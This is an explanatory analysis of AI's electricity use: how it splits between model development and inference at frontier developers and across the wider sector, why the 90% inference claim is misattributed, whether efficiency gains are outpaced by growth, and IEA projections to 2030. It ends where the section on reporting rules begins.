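Worldwide, running AI models probably uses more electricity than developing them. At the companies that build the most capable models, though, development accounted for about half or more of computing spending in 2024 and 2025. Both can be true because those companies use a minority of the world's AI computing power. Nobody has metered the split for the whole sector, and most of the evidence on individual developers covers spending, which is only a rough guide to electricity use.

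### Evidence that running models uses more

The IEA wrote in 2026 that the balance of AI's energy consumption "has already shifted decisively from training to inference". It gave no figures and did not say whether training includes experiments. The same report lists large-scale training first among the possible uses of the capacity that AI companies are planning. The IEA may well be right, but its statement adds little to the figures that Google and Meta have published.

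Google's figures are the most useful because they measure energy across a whole company. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and colleagues examined one week in April of each year from 2019 to 2021. In each week, inference used about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy, and training used the rest. All three weeks came before ChatGPT's release, so the figures show little about a company whose main product is a large language model.

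Meta's split looks more uneven. In a 2022 paper on the company's systems, Wu and colleagues put 70% of its AI power capacity in inference, 20% in training and 10% in experiments. Inference's share of the energy used is probably lower, because inference servers need enough capacity for the busiest hour of the day and are likely to draw a smaller part of it on average than training servers do. For one large recommendation model, the researchers reported that inference used 40% of the energy, experiments and training 29%, and storing and preparing data 31%. Leaving out the data work, inference's share was 58%, almost the same as at Google.

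Niu and colleagues cite a higher figure, a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will dedicate over 80% of data-centre accelerators to inference by 2028. Inference's share of energy would match its share of accelerators only if all the chips were used equally heavily.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

The most widely repeated claim is that inference accounts for 80 to 90% of AI's energy use. Niu and colleagues put it at more than 90%, citing a 2019 source from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Masthan Ali and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of efficient-inference research, put it at nearly 90% of a model's lifetime energy use and also attribute the figure to Amazon.

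Amazon's own claim was about cost, and it goes back at least to a November 2018 press release, in which Amazon Web Services (2018) stated that for every dollar spent on training, nine are spent on inference. A year later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told a conference that companies using machine learning at scale spend most of their money on predictions, according to ZDNet's *AWS announces EC2 instance based on custom-built Inferentia chip*. Amazon Web Services' product page *Amazon EC2 Inf1 Instances* has a weaker version of the claim, that inference is "often" up to 90% of infrastructure spending.

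The 90% figure came to refer to a different quantity as people repeated it. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues cited Amazon for the claim that inference makes up 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud, and Nvidia for an estimate of 80 to 90% of the workload. By 2025, it was being cited as inference's share of energy use. None of these sources describes an energy measurement that supports the figure.

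The nine-to-one ratio probably overstated inference's share of the energy even among Amazon's customers. Many of them were renting whole GPU servers for inference and leaving them mostly idle, so the press release advertised a service that let them pay for a fraction of a GPU and save up to 75%. If inference chips therefore drew half as much power on average as training chips, and every chip-hour cost the same, a nine-to-one ratio in dollars would be 4.5 to one in energy, and inference's share would be 82%.

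The claim also described businesses unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend billions of dollars on experiments with new models. Amazon's customers in 2018 included carmakers, hospitals and retailers that wanted to add predictions to their products and had no reason to spend that much on experiments.

### What frontier developers spend

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have spent at least as much on development as on inference in the years for which figures exist. Epoch AI's earlier estimates are that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between the two.

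The figures for Anthropic come from financial projections that The Information reported in December 2025. They included $4.1 billion for training models that year. Epoch AI estimated the inference cost from the company's revenue of $4.5 billion and its gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of providing the service. The estimate counts all of that cost as inference, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are firmer and come from their stock-exchange filings.

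| Company and period | Spending on development per dollar of inference | Development share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $2.50 | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $1 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.50 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $3.70 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $20 | 95% |

The two Chinese companies had revenues of only $53 million and $27 million in these periods. A company with few customers spends little on inference, however large its models, so a high development share can mean that it doesn't have many users yet. OpenAI's development share fell as its revenue grew.

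OpenAI's audited accounts support the rough split for 2025. The *Financial Times* received the accounts from the journalist Ed Zitron and confirmed them with people familiar with the matter, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Research and development cost $19.18 billion, according to TechSpot, and the cost of revenue (what OpenAI spent to provide its services) was $7.5 billion. Comparing these totals directly would exaggerate the development share, because the first includes researchers' pay.

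A better comparison counts only the $10.59 billion of the research budget that went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of computing. If all of that paid for computing, development took 59% of the combined spending on computing for development and inference. The share falls to 52% if we instead use the $9 billion that OpenAI had projected for research computing and the research firm Sacra's figure of $8.4 billion for inference.

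Sacra's inference figure is higher than the cost of revenue in the accounts, although the cost of revenue would normally include inference. OpenAI may record some of the cost of serving free users under another heading, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the development share stays between 50 and 60%.

### Signs of change in 2026

Anthropic probably spent more on inference than on development in 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October for a planned share sale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Sacra puts computing and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. This total includes both development and inference.

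Revenue gives a rough idea of the split. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times that quarter's computing and infrastructure expense of $9.86 billion, or about $17 billion, which brings its nine-month revenue to about $33 billion. Inference would be more than half of the $18.8 billion Anthropic spent on computing over the nine months if it cost more than 28 cents per dollar of revenue. In 2025 it cost about 60 cents. The cost must have fallen since, because 60% of $33 billion is more than Anthropic's total computing spending. But it would have had to fall by more than half for development to remain the larger expense.

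Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to Anthropic's models and may run them on computers that don't appear in Anthropic's expenses. If much of the revenue came that way, this calculation overstates Anthropic's own inference bill.

OpenAI may be moving in the other direction. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sacra projects $14.1 billion for inference, which would be only 28% of the total. That share is probably too low, since OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 35% in the first half of the third quarter alone, and the projection may not have allowed for such growth. Some of the $50 billion may also pay for capacity that isn't yet in use.

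### From money to electricity

Dividing spending by the price per chip-hour gives chip-hours, which convert to electricity in the same way as for a training run. Development's share of spending equals its share of electricity only if a dollar buys as much electricity for development as for inference. At OpenAI in 2024, a dollar of inference would have had to buy 2.5 times as much electricity as a dollar of development for the two to use equal amounts. At Anthropic in 2025, it would have had to buy 1.5 times as much. For OpenAI in 2025, almost any difference in electricity per dollar could determine which used more.

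Differences of this size occur between companies. An internal OpenAI memo estimated Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.9 GW. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud computing bill that year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. On those figures, Anthropic had about 1.7 times as much capacity per dollar spent as OpenAI. Timing may explain part of the difference, because capacity that arrived late in the year would have added little to that year's bill. The figure for Anthropic's capacity is also a competitor's estimate.

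Prices can also change quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and part of another. If the payment covered only the first site, the price would be up to about $5.70 per chip-hour, compared with the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for earlier years. The true price must be lower because the deal also covers chips at the second site, but Epoch AI suspects it includes a large premium. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If the company rented that capacity to serve customers, its 2026 spending overstates the share of electricity that went to inference.

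It is hard to know whether the conversion overstates or understates development's share overall. Under Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, an inference server averages 36% of its rated power. If development servers average 70%, an even split of chip-hours would mean that development used 66% of the electricity. But frontier developers are short of chips and probably keep their inference servers busier than that. Using older chips for inference would lower development's share. If a company served customers on chips that rented for half the price and drew two thirds as much power, each dollar spent on inference would buy a third more electricity, and OpenAI's development share for 2024 would fall from 71% to 65%.

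OpenAI's power capacity gives a check that doesn't depend on prices. It grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so the average for the year was perhaps 1.2 GW. With the load factor of 0.70 that Guidi and colleagues used for sites with a lot of AI training, the company's electricity use would be:

1.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.70 = 7.4 TWh

Half of that is 3.7 TWh for development, a little below the 4 to 8 TWh implied by OpenAI's projected research spending and rental prices. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that converting spending to electricity isn't wildly wrong for OpenAI. Their agreement doesn't confirm that development uses half the power, because nobody outside the company knows how it divides the power.

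### Frontier developers' share of AI computing

The pre-ChatGPT figures for Google and Meta cover a different part of the AI industry from the later figures for frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the AI computing power in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. The laboratories at Google and Meta that build frontier models probably used about another 15%, which would put the five companies' combined share below half. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are more tentative than most of its data.

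Its later figures for the same date lead to a similar result. Epoch AI measures each developer's computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak speed:

| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions), December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
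| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 6.1 | |

By then, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If chips take three months to install, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and the developers used 51%. They therefore used about half of the running chips at most, and probably well under half.

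Much of the remaining computing power goes to products that have little to do with frontier models. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and sells access to Google's own Gemini models. Meta used about half of its chips for recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Epoch AI also mentions smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and uses in image and sound generation, biology and robotics. Many of these users run models developed by others, so almost all of their computing is inference.

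A weighted average shows whether both sets of evidence can be right:

overall development share = 0.38 × frontier share + 0.62 × share elsewhere

No recent figure exists for the development share outside the five companies. The older figures are 10% from Amazon's cost ratio, 30% from Meta's capacity and 40% from Google's energy measurements.

| Development share elsewhere | Frontier share 50% | Frontier share 60% | Frontier share 70% |
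|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| 30% | 38% | 41% | 45% |
| 40% | 44% | 48% | 51% |

Inference takes the larger share in eight of the nine cases. If development takes 30% of computing elsewhere, frontier developers would have to devote 83% of theirs to it for the worldwide split to be even. The IEA can therefore be right about the sector even though OpenAI and Anthropic spent at least as much on development as on inference in 2025. "Decisively" seems too strong, since several plausible combinations put development above 40%.

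These are shares of computing power. Frontier developers' share of the electricity is probably smaller, because they tend to have newer chips, which do more calculations for each watt. The 7.4 TWh calculated for OpenAI is about 5% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, compared with the company's 10 to 15% of computing power. Part of the difference arises because the 10 to 15% is for the end of a year in which OpenAI grew faster than the rest of the industry. If frontier developers used 20% of AI's electricity and put 60% of it into development, while others put 30% of theirs into development, development would take 36% of the total.

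Even for frontier models, the companies' accounts leave out some inference. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that counting this inference would add about 25% to each developer's computing power, with an upper limit of 50% for OpenAI. Adding 25% would lower development's share for 2025 from 50% to 40% at OpenAI and from 60% to 48% at Anthropic. Inference may therefore have used more computing than development for both companies' models that year.

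### How many answers equal a training run?

People often compare training with inference by asking how many answers use as much electricity as one training run:

answers needed = development energy ÷ energy per answer

The example training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used 112 GWh. At 0.3 Wh per answer, the same electricity would produce about 370 billion answers. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, and at that rate it would give 370 billion answers in about 150 days.

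112 GWh ÷ 0.3 Wh = 373 billion answers

373 billion ÷ 2.5 billion a day = 149 days

This result counts only the final training run and leaves out the experiments. On that basis, inference uses more electricity than training for any popular model that stays in use for more than five months. If total development energy is ten times that of the final run, roughly OpenAI's ratio for spending in 2024, it comes to 1,120 GWh. ChatGPT would have to give 3.7 trillion answers to use that much, which would take about four years. Few models stay in use for nearly that long, so on these numbers a developer would use more electricity creating a model than running it.

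The energy per answer matters just as much. A figure of 0.3 Wh describes a short text answer, not the average of everything a company's chips do for its customers. If OpenAI used half of its 7.4 TWh for inference in 2025, and ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts every day, the average would be:

3.7 TWh ÷ (2.5 billion × 365) = about 4 Wh per prompt

That average is too high for ChatGPT itself, because the 3.7 TWh also covers programmers' use of the models, video generation and agents. It does include idle chips, reasoning and long documents, which a figure for a short answer leaves out. The table shows how long ChatGPT would take to match each amount of development energy at 2.5 billion prompts a day:

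| Average energy per prompt | Final run only (112 GWh) | All development (1,120 GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Wh | 149 days | 4.1 years |
| 1 Wh | 45 days | 1.2 years |
| 4 Wh | 11 days | 112 days |

The break-even time ranges from eleven days to four years, depending on what the calculation includes. The comparison is most misleading when it sets a narrow figure for one side against a broad figure for the other. For example, development looks trivial if only the final training run is compared with all inference, and inference looks trivial if only short text answers are compared with all development.

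The calculation also treats development as ending when a model is released. Frontier developers start work on the next model well before then, so annual totals are a better comparison. Answering 2.5 billion short queries a day would use 0.27 TWh a year, a small fraction of the 3.7 TWh used for OpenAI's development in 2025. But all of OpenAI's inference together used about as much as its development.

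### Work that is both development and inference

Some of the electricity used to develop a model powers inference, mainly to write trial answers in reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic training data. The chips do the same work as when they answer customers, but the requests come from inside the company.

Inference accounted for an estimated 28% of the development energy in the Olmo 3 project, or about 3.5 of 12.3 GWh. Generating training data took about 2.0 GWh. Reinforcement learning took 17% of the remaining GPU-hours. If it used the same share of the remaining energy, and 87% of that went into generating answers, as it did in the post-training of the larger reasoning model, the answers took about 1.5 GWh.

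Applying that 28% to the spending of OpenAI and Anthropic changes which category is larger:

| Company and year | Development, classified by purpose | Training, classified by type of computation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 71% | 51% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 43% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 36% |

Anthropic spent more on development than on serving customers in 2025, but most of its spending on computation went to inference, because development also uses inference. The exact share of development spending that went to inference is unknown, because the estimate is based on Olmo 3, a much smaller project. Frontier developers may well use a larger share of their computation for reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 did, which would move the balance further towards inference.

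Developers' own use of AI agents is harder to classify because it can run on the same servers as customers' requests. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If 2,000 researchers each used that much on 250 days a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. List prices normally include a profit margin, so the computing itself would cost less, but a few very heavy users could raise the mean well above the median.

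At that scale, moving the agents from one category to the other would hardly change OpenAI's split. The agents could matter more later as they become more capable. OpenAI estimated that they completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks it gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The additional electricity used by any experiments the agents start would count as development either way.

Electricity that one company uses for inference can also help develop another company's model. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers, for example. The electricity used to generate those answers would count as inference at Anthropic, even if they helped develop a competitor's model. The same is true whenever a company pays to use another company's frontier model to write training data for its own model.

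Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and research agents belong with development when the aim is to decide how much development energy to attribute to each answer, but they are better grouped with inference when the aim is to predict how heavily a data centre's chips will be used.

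## Why is total use rising while each task takes less energy?

AI's electricity use is rising because people and companies are giving models more tasks, and more demanding ones, faster than the energy needed for a given task is falling. Developers also use more electricity every year to build new models. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3%.

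The total has two parts:

total energy = development energy + users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token

For images and video, energy per item replaces the last two terms. Energy per token has been falling fast, while the other terms have been rising. The terms also affect one another. For example, a longer task raises the energy per token, and lower energy per token may lead people to use more tokens.

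### How fast energy per task is falling

The IEA estimates that the energy used per task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. The most detailed evidence comes from Google, where the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines. These multiply to about 32, so new chips and more efficient buildings can have added very little unless Google counted their effect under "models".

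The researchers don't break down the factor of 23 any further, but the likely causes they list include mixture-of-experts designs, lower-precision numbers, speculative decoding and distillation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. In distillation, a large model trains a smaller one to give similar answers, and the smaller one can also run in larger batches.

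Part of the drop may have come from Google moving ordinary prompts to a smaller model. Google's median is one model's average, so such a move could lower it sharply in one step. Those prompts would use less energy, but the move wouldn't reduce the energy used by prompts that still go to a larger model.

Algorithms and chips alone don't improve tenfold in a year. The IEA cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. That estimate is for training, and it predates reasoning models, so it may be a poor guide to current progress. Leading AI chips have gained 30 to 40% a year in operations per watt over the past decade. Together these give:

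2.8 × 1.35 = 3.8

Getting from 3.8 to 10 requires a further factor of 2.6 from larger batches, less idle time and other improvements in how companies run their models. Companies can save that much on a service that starts out inefficient, but the savings run out once its chips are busy. Tenfold a year therefore describes the recent past reasonably well, but it is risky to project that rate forward.

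Chip efficiency is also improving more slowly as transistors become harder to shrink, according to the IEA. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the B200 typically used 35% less energy than the H100 for the same language task. The two chips came out about two years apart, so the number of tasks completed per unit of energy rose by roughly 24% a year.

Each new chip also draws more power. Nvidia's data-centre chips were rated at about 400 watts in 2020, and the Blackwell generation is rated at 1,000. If operations per watt grew by 35% a year for five years, they would rise 4.5-fold. An operator who replaced old chips one for one with chips that draw 2.5 times the power would then get 11 times the computing, but would also use 2.5 times the electricity.

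Making data centre buildings more efficient now saves less energy than it once did. In the 2010s, demand for digital services grew quickly while data centres' electricity use rose much more slowly, largely because companies moved their software from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies can't repeat this saving because they started out in the efficient data centres. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by a quarter, but at Google's PUE of 1.09, removing all the remaining overhead would save only 8%.

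### What is growing

The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If chips do 35% more computation per unit of energy each year, a run that uses twice the power of the previous year's and lasts as long does 2.7 times as much computation. Developers used better chips and algorithms to train larger models rather than to train equally good ones with less electricity. Ostrovsky argues that the resulting improvement in ability attracted more customers. The power of the largest run is only a rough guide to development energy, because most of that energy goes to experiments.

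ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1 billion in June 2026. Its user count multiplied by between 2.4 and 3.3 a year, depending on the starting month in 2023. The IEA gives a similar rate for the industry, where major providers report three times as many active users as a year earlier. This growth can't last long, because two more years of tripling would take ChatGPT to 9 billion users, more than the world's population.

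Nobody publishes good figures for tasks per user or tokens per task, but revenue gives a clue. The same providers reported five times as much revenue, so revenue per user rose about 1.7-fold. Token prices have been falling, which suggests that work per user rose by more than that.

Much of the extra work comes from reasoning, agents and video, which use tens to thousands of times as much energy per task as a short text answer. Agents also remove a natural limit on use, the number of answers a person can read in a day. They use CPUs as well as GPUs. Mytton quotes Amazon's statement that agents are "driving massive CPU demand", so a forecast that counts only accelerators will miss some of the growth.

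The growth in electricity use gives a rough check on these rates. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 and AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, they did 15 times as much work. A threefold rise in users would explain part of that increase, and the remaining factor of 5 would come from development and from more and heavier tasks per user. If energy per task fell only 3.8-fold, the remaining factor is 1.9. The lower figure may be closer for the sector as a whole, because a tenfold saving on chatbot answers doesn't mean a tenfold saving on training or recommendations.

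### How a tenfold saving can disappear

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, who each send it five requests a day and get answers of 600 tokens. A year later, energy per token has fallen tenfold and the number of users has tripled. Of the requests, 90% are still ordinary chat, but 8% now use reasoning and average 7,000 tokens, and 2% go to an agent that writes 50,000. The average rises to 2,100 tokens:

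0.90 × 600 + 0.08 × 7,000 + 0.02 × 50,000 = 2,100

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (millions) | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Tasks per user per day | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 |
| Tokens per task | 600 | 2,100 | × 3.5 |
| Energy per token (Wh) | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | ÷ 10 |
| Energy per day (MWh) | 150 | 189 | × 1.26 |

The service uses 26% more electricity, although each token takes a tenth as much. Requests to the agent make up 2% of the total and account for nearly half of the energy. The median request is still an ordinary chat of 600 tokens, and its energy falls from 0.3 to 0.03 Wh. A company in this position could truthfully announce a tenfold improvement for the median prompt in a year when its total electricity use rose.

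The increase would probably be larger for a real service, because tokens in a long context take more energy than tokens in a short one. Development also adds to the increase. If the company used 50 GWh for development in the first year and 100 GWh in the second, its total use would rise from 105 to 169 GWh, or 61%.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. The IEA applies the idea to AI, arguing that efficiency lowers costs and makes AI tools more capable and accessible, so more people use them.

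Efficiency and use can rise together without one causing the other. If the energy per task halves and the lower cost leads people to do 50% more tasks, total energy falls by 25%. The extra tasks cancel half of the saving, which economists call a rebound of 50%. The Jevons paradox requires a rebound of more than 100%, so in this example the lower cost would have to lead people to do more than twice as many tasks.

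How much people respond to price is called the price elasticity of demand, ε, roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1% cut in price. If the price of a task falls in proportion to its energy, then:

total energy ∝ (energy per task)<sup>1 − ε</sup>

Total energy rises as tasks become more efficient only if ε is greater than 1.

The price of a task doesn't always fall in proportion to its energy use, however, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, uses about 11 cents' worth of electricity an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 4 to 7% of the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed for renting the chip. Halving only the electricity use would make a task just 2 to 4% cheaper, which seems very unlikely to make people double their use. Software that halves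 the chip time cuts the whole cost by nearly half. The paradox is therefore much more plausible for better software than for chips that only save electricity.

A good test would use a model that became cheaper to run but otherwise stayed the same. If its price fell by half, its use would have to more than double compared with similar models whose prices had not changed. Researchers would also have to exclude requests by customers who switched from a competitor, since those requests would have used electricity anyway.

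Mytton mentions a case that comes close, a 75% price cut for DeepSeek v4, a Chinese model. Use would have had to more than quadruple to pass the test, but Mytton gives no usage figures. The cut was also an introductory offer, so it may not reflect a fall in energy per token. Mytton makes the general claim conditional, writing that cheaper inference will increase total use "if demand is elastic".

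The growth in revenue could reflect elastic demand, better models, or both. Demand is elastic if use grows by more than the price falls, which raises total spending. But the models also improved a great deal in the same year, and customers would probably have bought more of a better product at the old price. The 2010s are a counterexample to any general law that greater efficiency drives up electricity use, because data centres became far more efficient in that decade and their electricity use grew much more slowly than demand for their services.

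Shortages make the rebound effect harder to detect. When chips are scarce, operators run all they can get, so electricity use depends mainly on the number of chips, while efficiency determines how much work they do. More efficient software could still raise electricity use later by making more data centres profitable to build, but this would take years and be hard to separate from other reasons for investment. Where the grid connection is the limit, an operator can use more efficient chips to do more computing with the same power. The site's electricity use then stays the same, a rebound of about 100%.

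The IEA isn't entirely consistent on this point. Its High Efficiency Case projection assumes better efficiency but the same demand for AI as in its central case, and therefore no rebound. A substantial rebound seems likely to fit recent growth better, but neither the IEA nor Mytton offers evidence that AI would use less electricity today if its models were still as inefficient as in 2023.

### The forecast that training's footprint would shrink

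Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink. Their forecast was about carbon rather than electricity, and it depended on the rest of the field adopting the practices they recommended, including efficient models, specialised chips, large cloud data centres and locations with cleaner power.

So far, the energy used by the largest training runs has grown. GPT-3 took 1.29 GWh in 2020 and Grok 4 took an estimated 310 GWh in 2025, about 240 times as much. For emissions per run to stay level, the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour would have had to fall by a factor of about 240. Ostrovsky reports that the non-renewable share of data centres' energy instead rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, as operators turned to gas turbines.

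Two training runs are too few to represent the whole sector, but wider figures also suggest that total use is rising. The rough estimate of 3.7 TWh for OpenAI's development work in 2025 equals the energy used by about 2,900 GPT-3 training runs. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA expects emissions from data centres as a whole to keep growing for the rest of the decade.

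The forecast was more accurate for Google itself, at least under the company's preferred "market-based" accounting, which credits it for the clean power it buys. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's emissions from electricity fell by this measure between 2023 and 2024, although its electricity use grew. Its emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by 30% under market-based accounting, but by only 6% when calculated from the grids that supplied its sites.

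Patterson and colleagues were right that the savings were available but, with data only up to 2021, they mistakenly expected the savings to outpace the growth in models. Training's footprint could still shrink one day, but the power drawn by the largest runs would first have to stop doubling every year.

### Projections to 2030

In the Base Case, the central projection in the IEA's April 2026 report, data centres' electricity use rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. The other three cases change the assumptions:

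| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Yearly accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold from 2025 to 2030, in line with industry forecasts | About 950 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections ease | Above the Base Case, but closer to it than in the IEA's 2025 report |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, and delays from local opposition and power supply | Below the Base Case |
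| High Efficiency | Same demand as the Base Case, with smaller and more efficient models and more computing outside data centres | Below the Base Case |

The IEA's Base Case implies that growth in AI's electricity use will slow sharply. Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, but the Base Case has it tripling by 2030, which requires growth of only about 25% a year. If it kept growing by 50% a year, these sites alone would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030 instead of 465 TWh. The projection therefore depends on the IEA's judgement that shortages will hold growth back.

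In November, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about 5% more than the April figure, though some of the difference may be rounding. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that the scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will meet all their pledges.

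The new outlook also tracks more construction. *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 93 giant AI sites could together draw 50 GW. At the load factor of 0.70 that Guidi and colleagues used for AI training sites, the 93 sites would use 307 TWh a year, two thirds of the April Base Case figure for all AI-focused data centres in 2030.

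Projections for the United States vary more. Mytton compares three sources:

| Source | Projection for US data centres | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024 report | 325–580 TWh in 2028 | Equipment shipments, with assumptions about use and PUE |
| IEA, 2025 report | 426 TWh in 2030 | A similar method, extended to the world |
| Electric Power Research Institute, 2026 report | 383–793 TWh in 2030 | Existing and announced projects, with assumptions about how many companies will finish |

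Mytton doubts the high ends of these ranges because companies have always had a financial incentive to become more efficient. They still do, but since 2023 they have used the savings mostly to do more computing, so the incentive is a weaker reason to expect low total energy use than it was in the 2010s.

Ostrovsky writes for Epoch AI that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the current trend continues. At a load factor of 0.70, that would be 613 TWh a year. This is well above the IEA's 426 TWh for all US data centres, and more than the IEA's Base Case gives for AI-focused sites worldwide. Epoch AI extends the current trend without considering what might interrupt it, while the IEA starts from what the industry expects to manufacture.

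### What could hold growth back

Memory is currently the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor and takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023, and the IEA expects them to have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes around two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least the end of 2027.

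Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. If those servers averaged 36 to 70% of their rated power, they would use 79 to 153 TWh a year, not counting cooling. If AI's electricity use grew by 50% a year, it would rise by about 78 TWh in 2026 and 116 TWh in 2027. The limit on memory production alone might therefore not slow this growth until 2027 or later.

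Other parts of the chip supply are also vulnerable. Capacity for packaging, the final stage of chip production, was short in 2025. In 2026 the conflict in the Middle East cut off helium from Qatar, which had produced about a third of the world's total. Chip factories use helium for cooling and have no equally good substitute.

Power equipment and grid connections take longer to expand than chip supply. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines about five, and a grid connection five to ten in many places. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. According to Ostrovsky, xAI had a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days by using gas turbines. But the IEA calculates that a site powered by its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cope with breakdowns and swings in load. It expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants to supply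 data centres by 2030.

Ostrovsky also writes that the US grid could free up 76 GW of capacity if data centres partly shut down at times of peak demand, cutting their yearly energy use by 0.25%. This is technically difficult, and operators with billions of dollars' worth of chips are reluctant to switch them off. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025.

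Finance may be the main limit on growth after the shortages ease. An advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its chips. The IEA's projection implies investment of $3.9 trillion in data centres of all kinds worldwide between 2026 and 2030. If the United States had 20 GW of AI data centres today, adding the 80 GW needed to reach Epoch AI's 100 GW would cost $3.2 trillion to $4 trillion, about as much as that worldwide total.

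The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, which will take almost all the cash their businesses generate, so they are borrowing more. In late 2025, investors became more cautious about whether AI would earn enough to justify the cost. If lenders lose confidence, construction could slow even where chips and power are available. Otherwise, the IEA thinks electricity use could exceed its projections after 2030, once new factories and power lines are finished.

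## What must developers and data centres report?

In the European Union, developers must document how much energy a model uses, and data centres must report how much they use. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) has proposed an annual survey of data centres, starting in 2027.

### Reporting on a model

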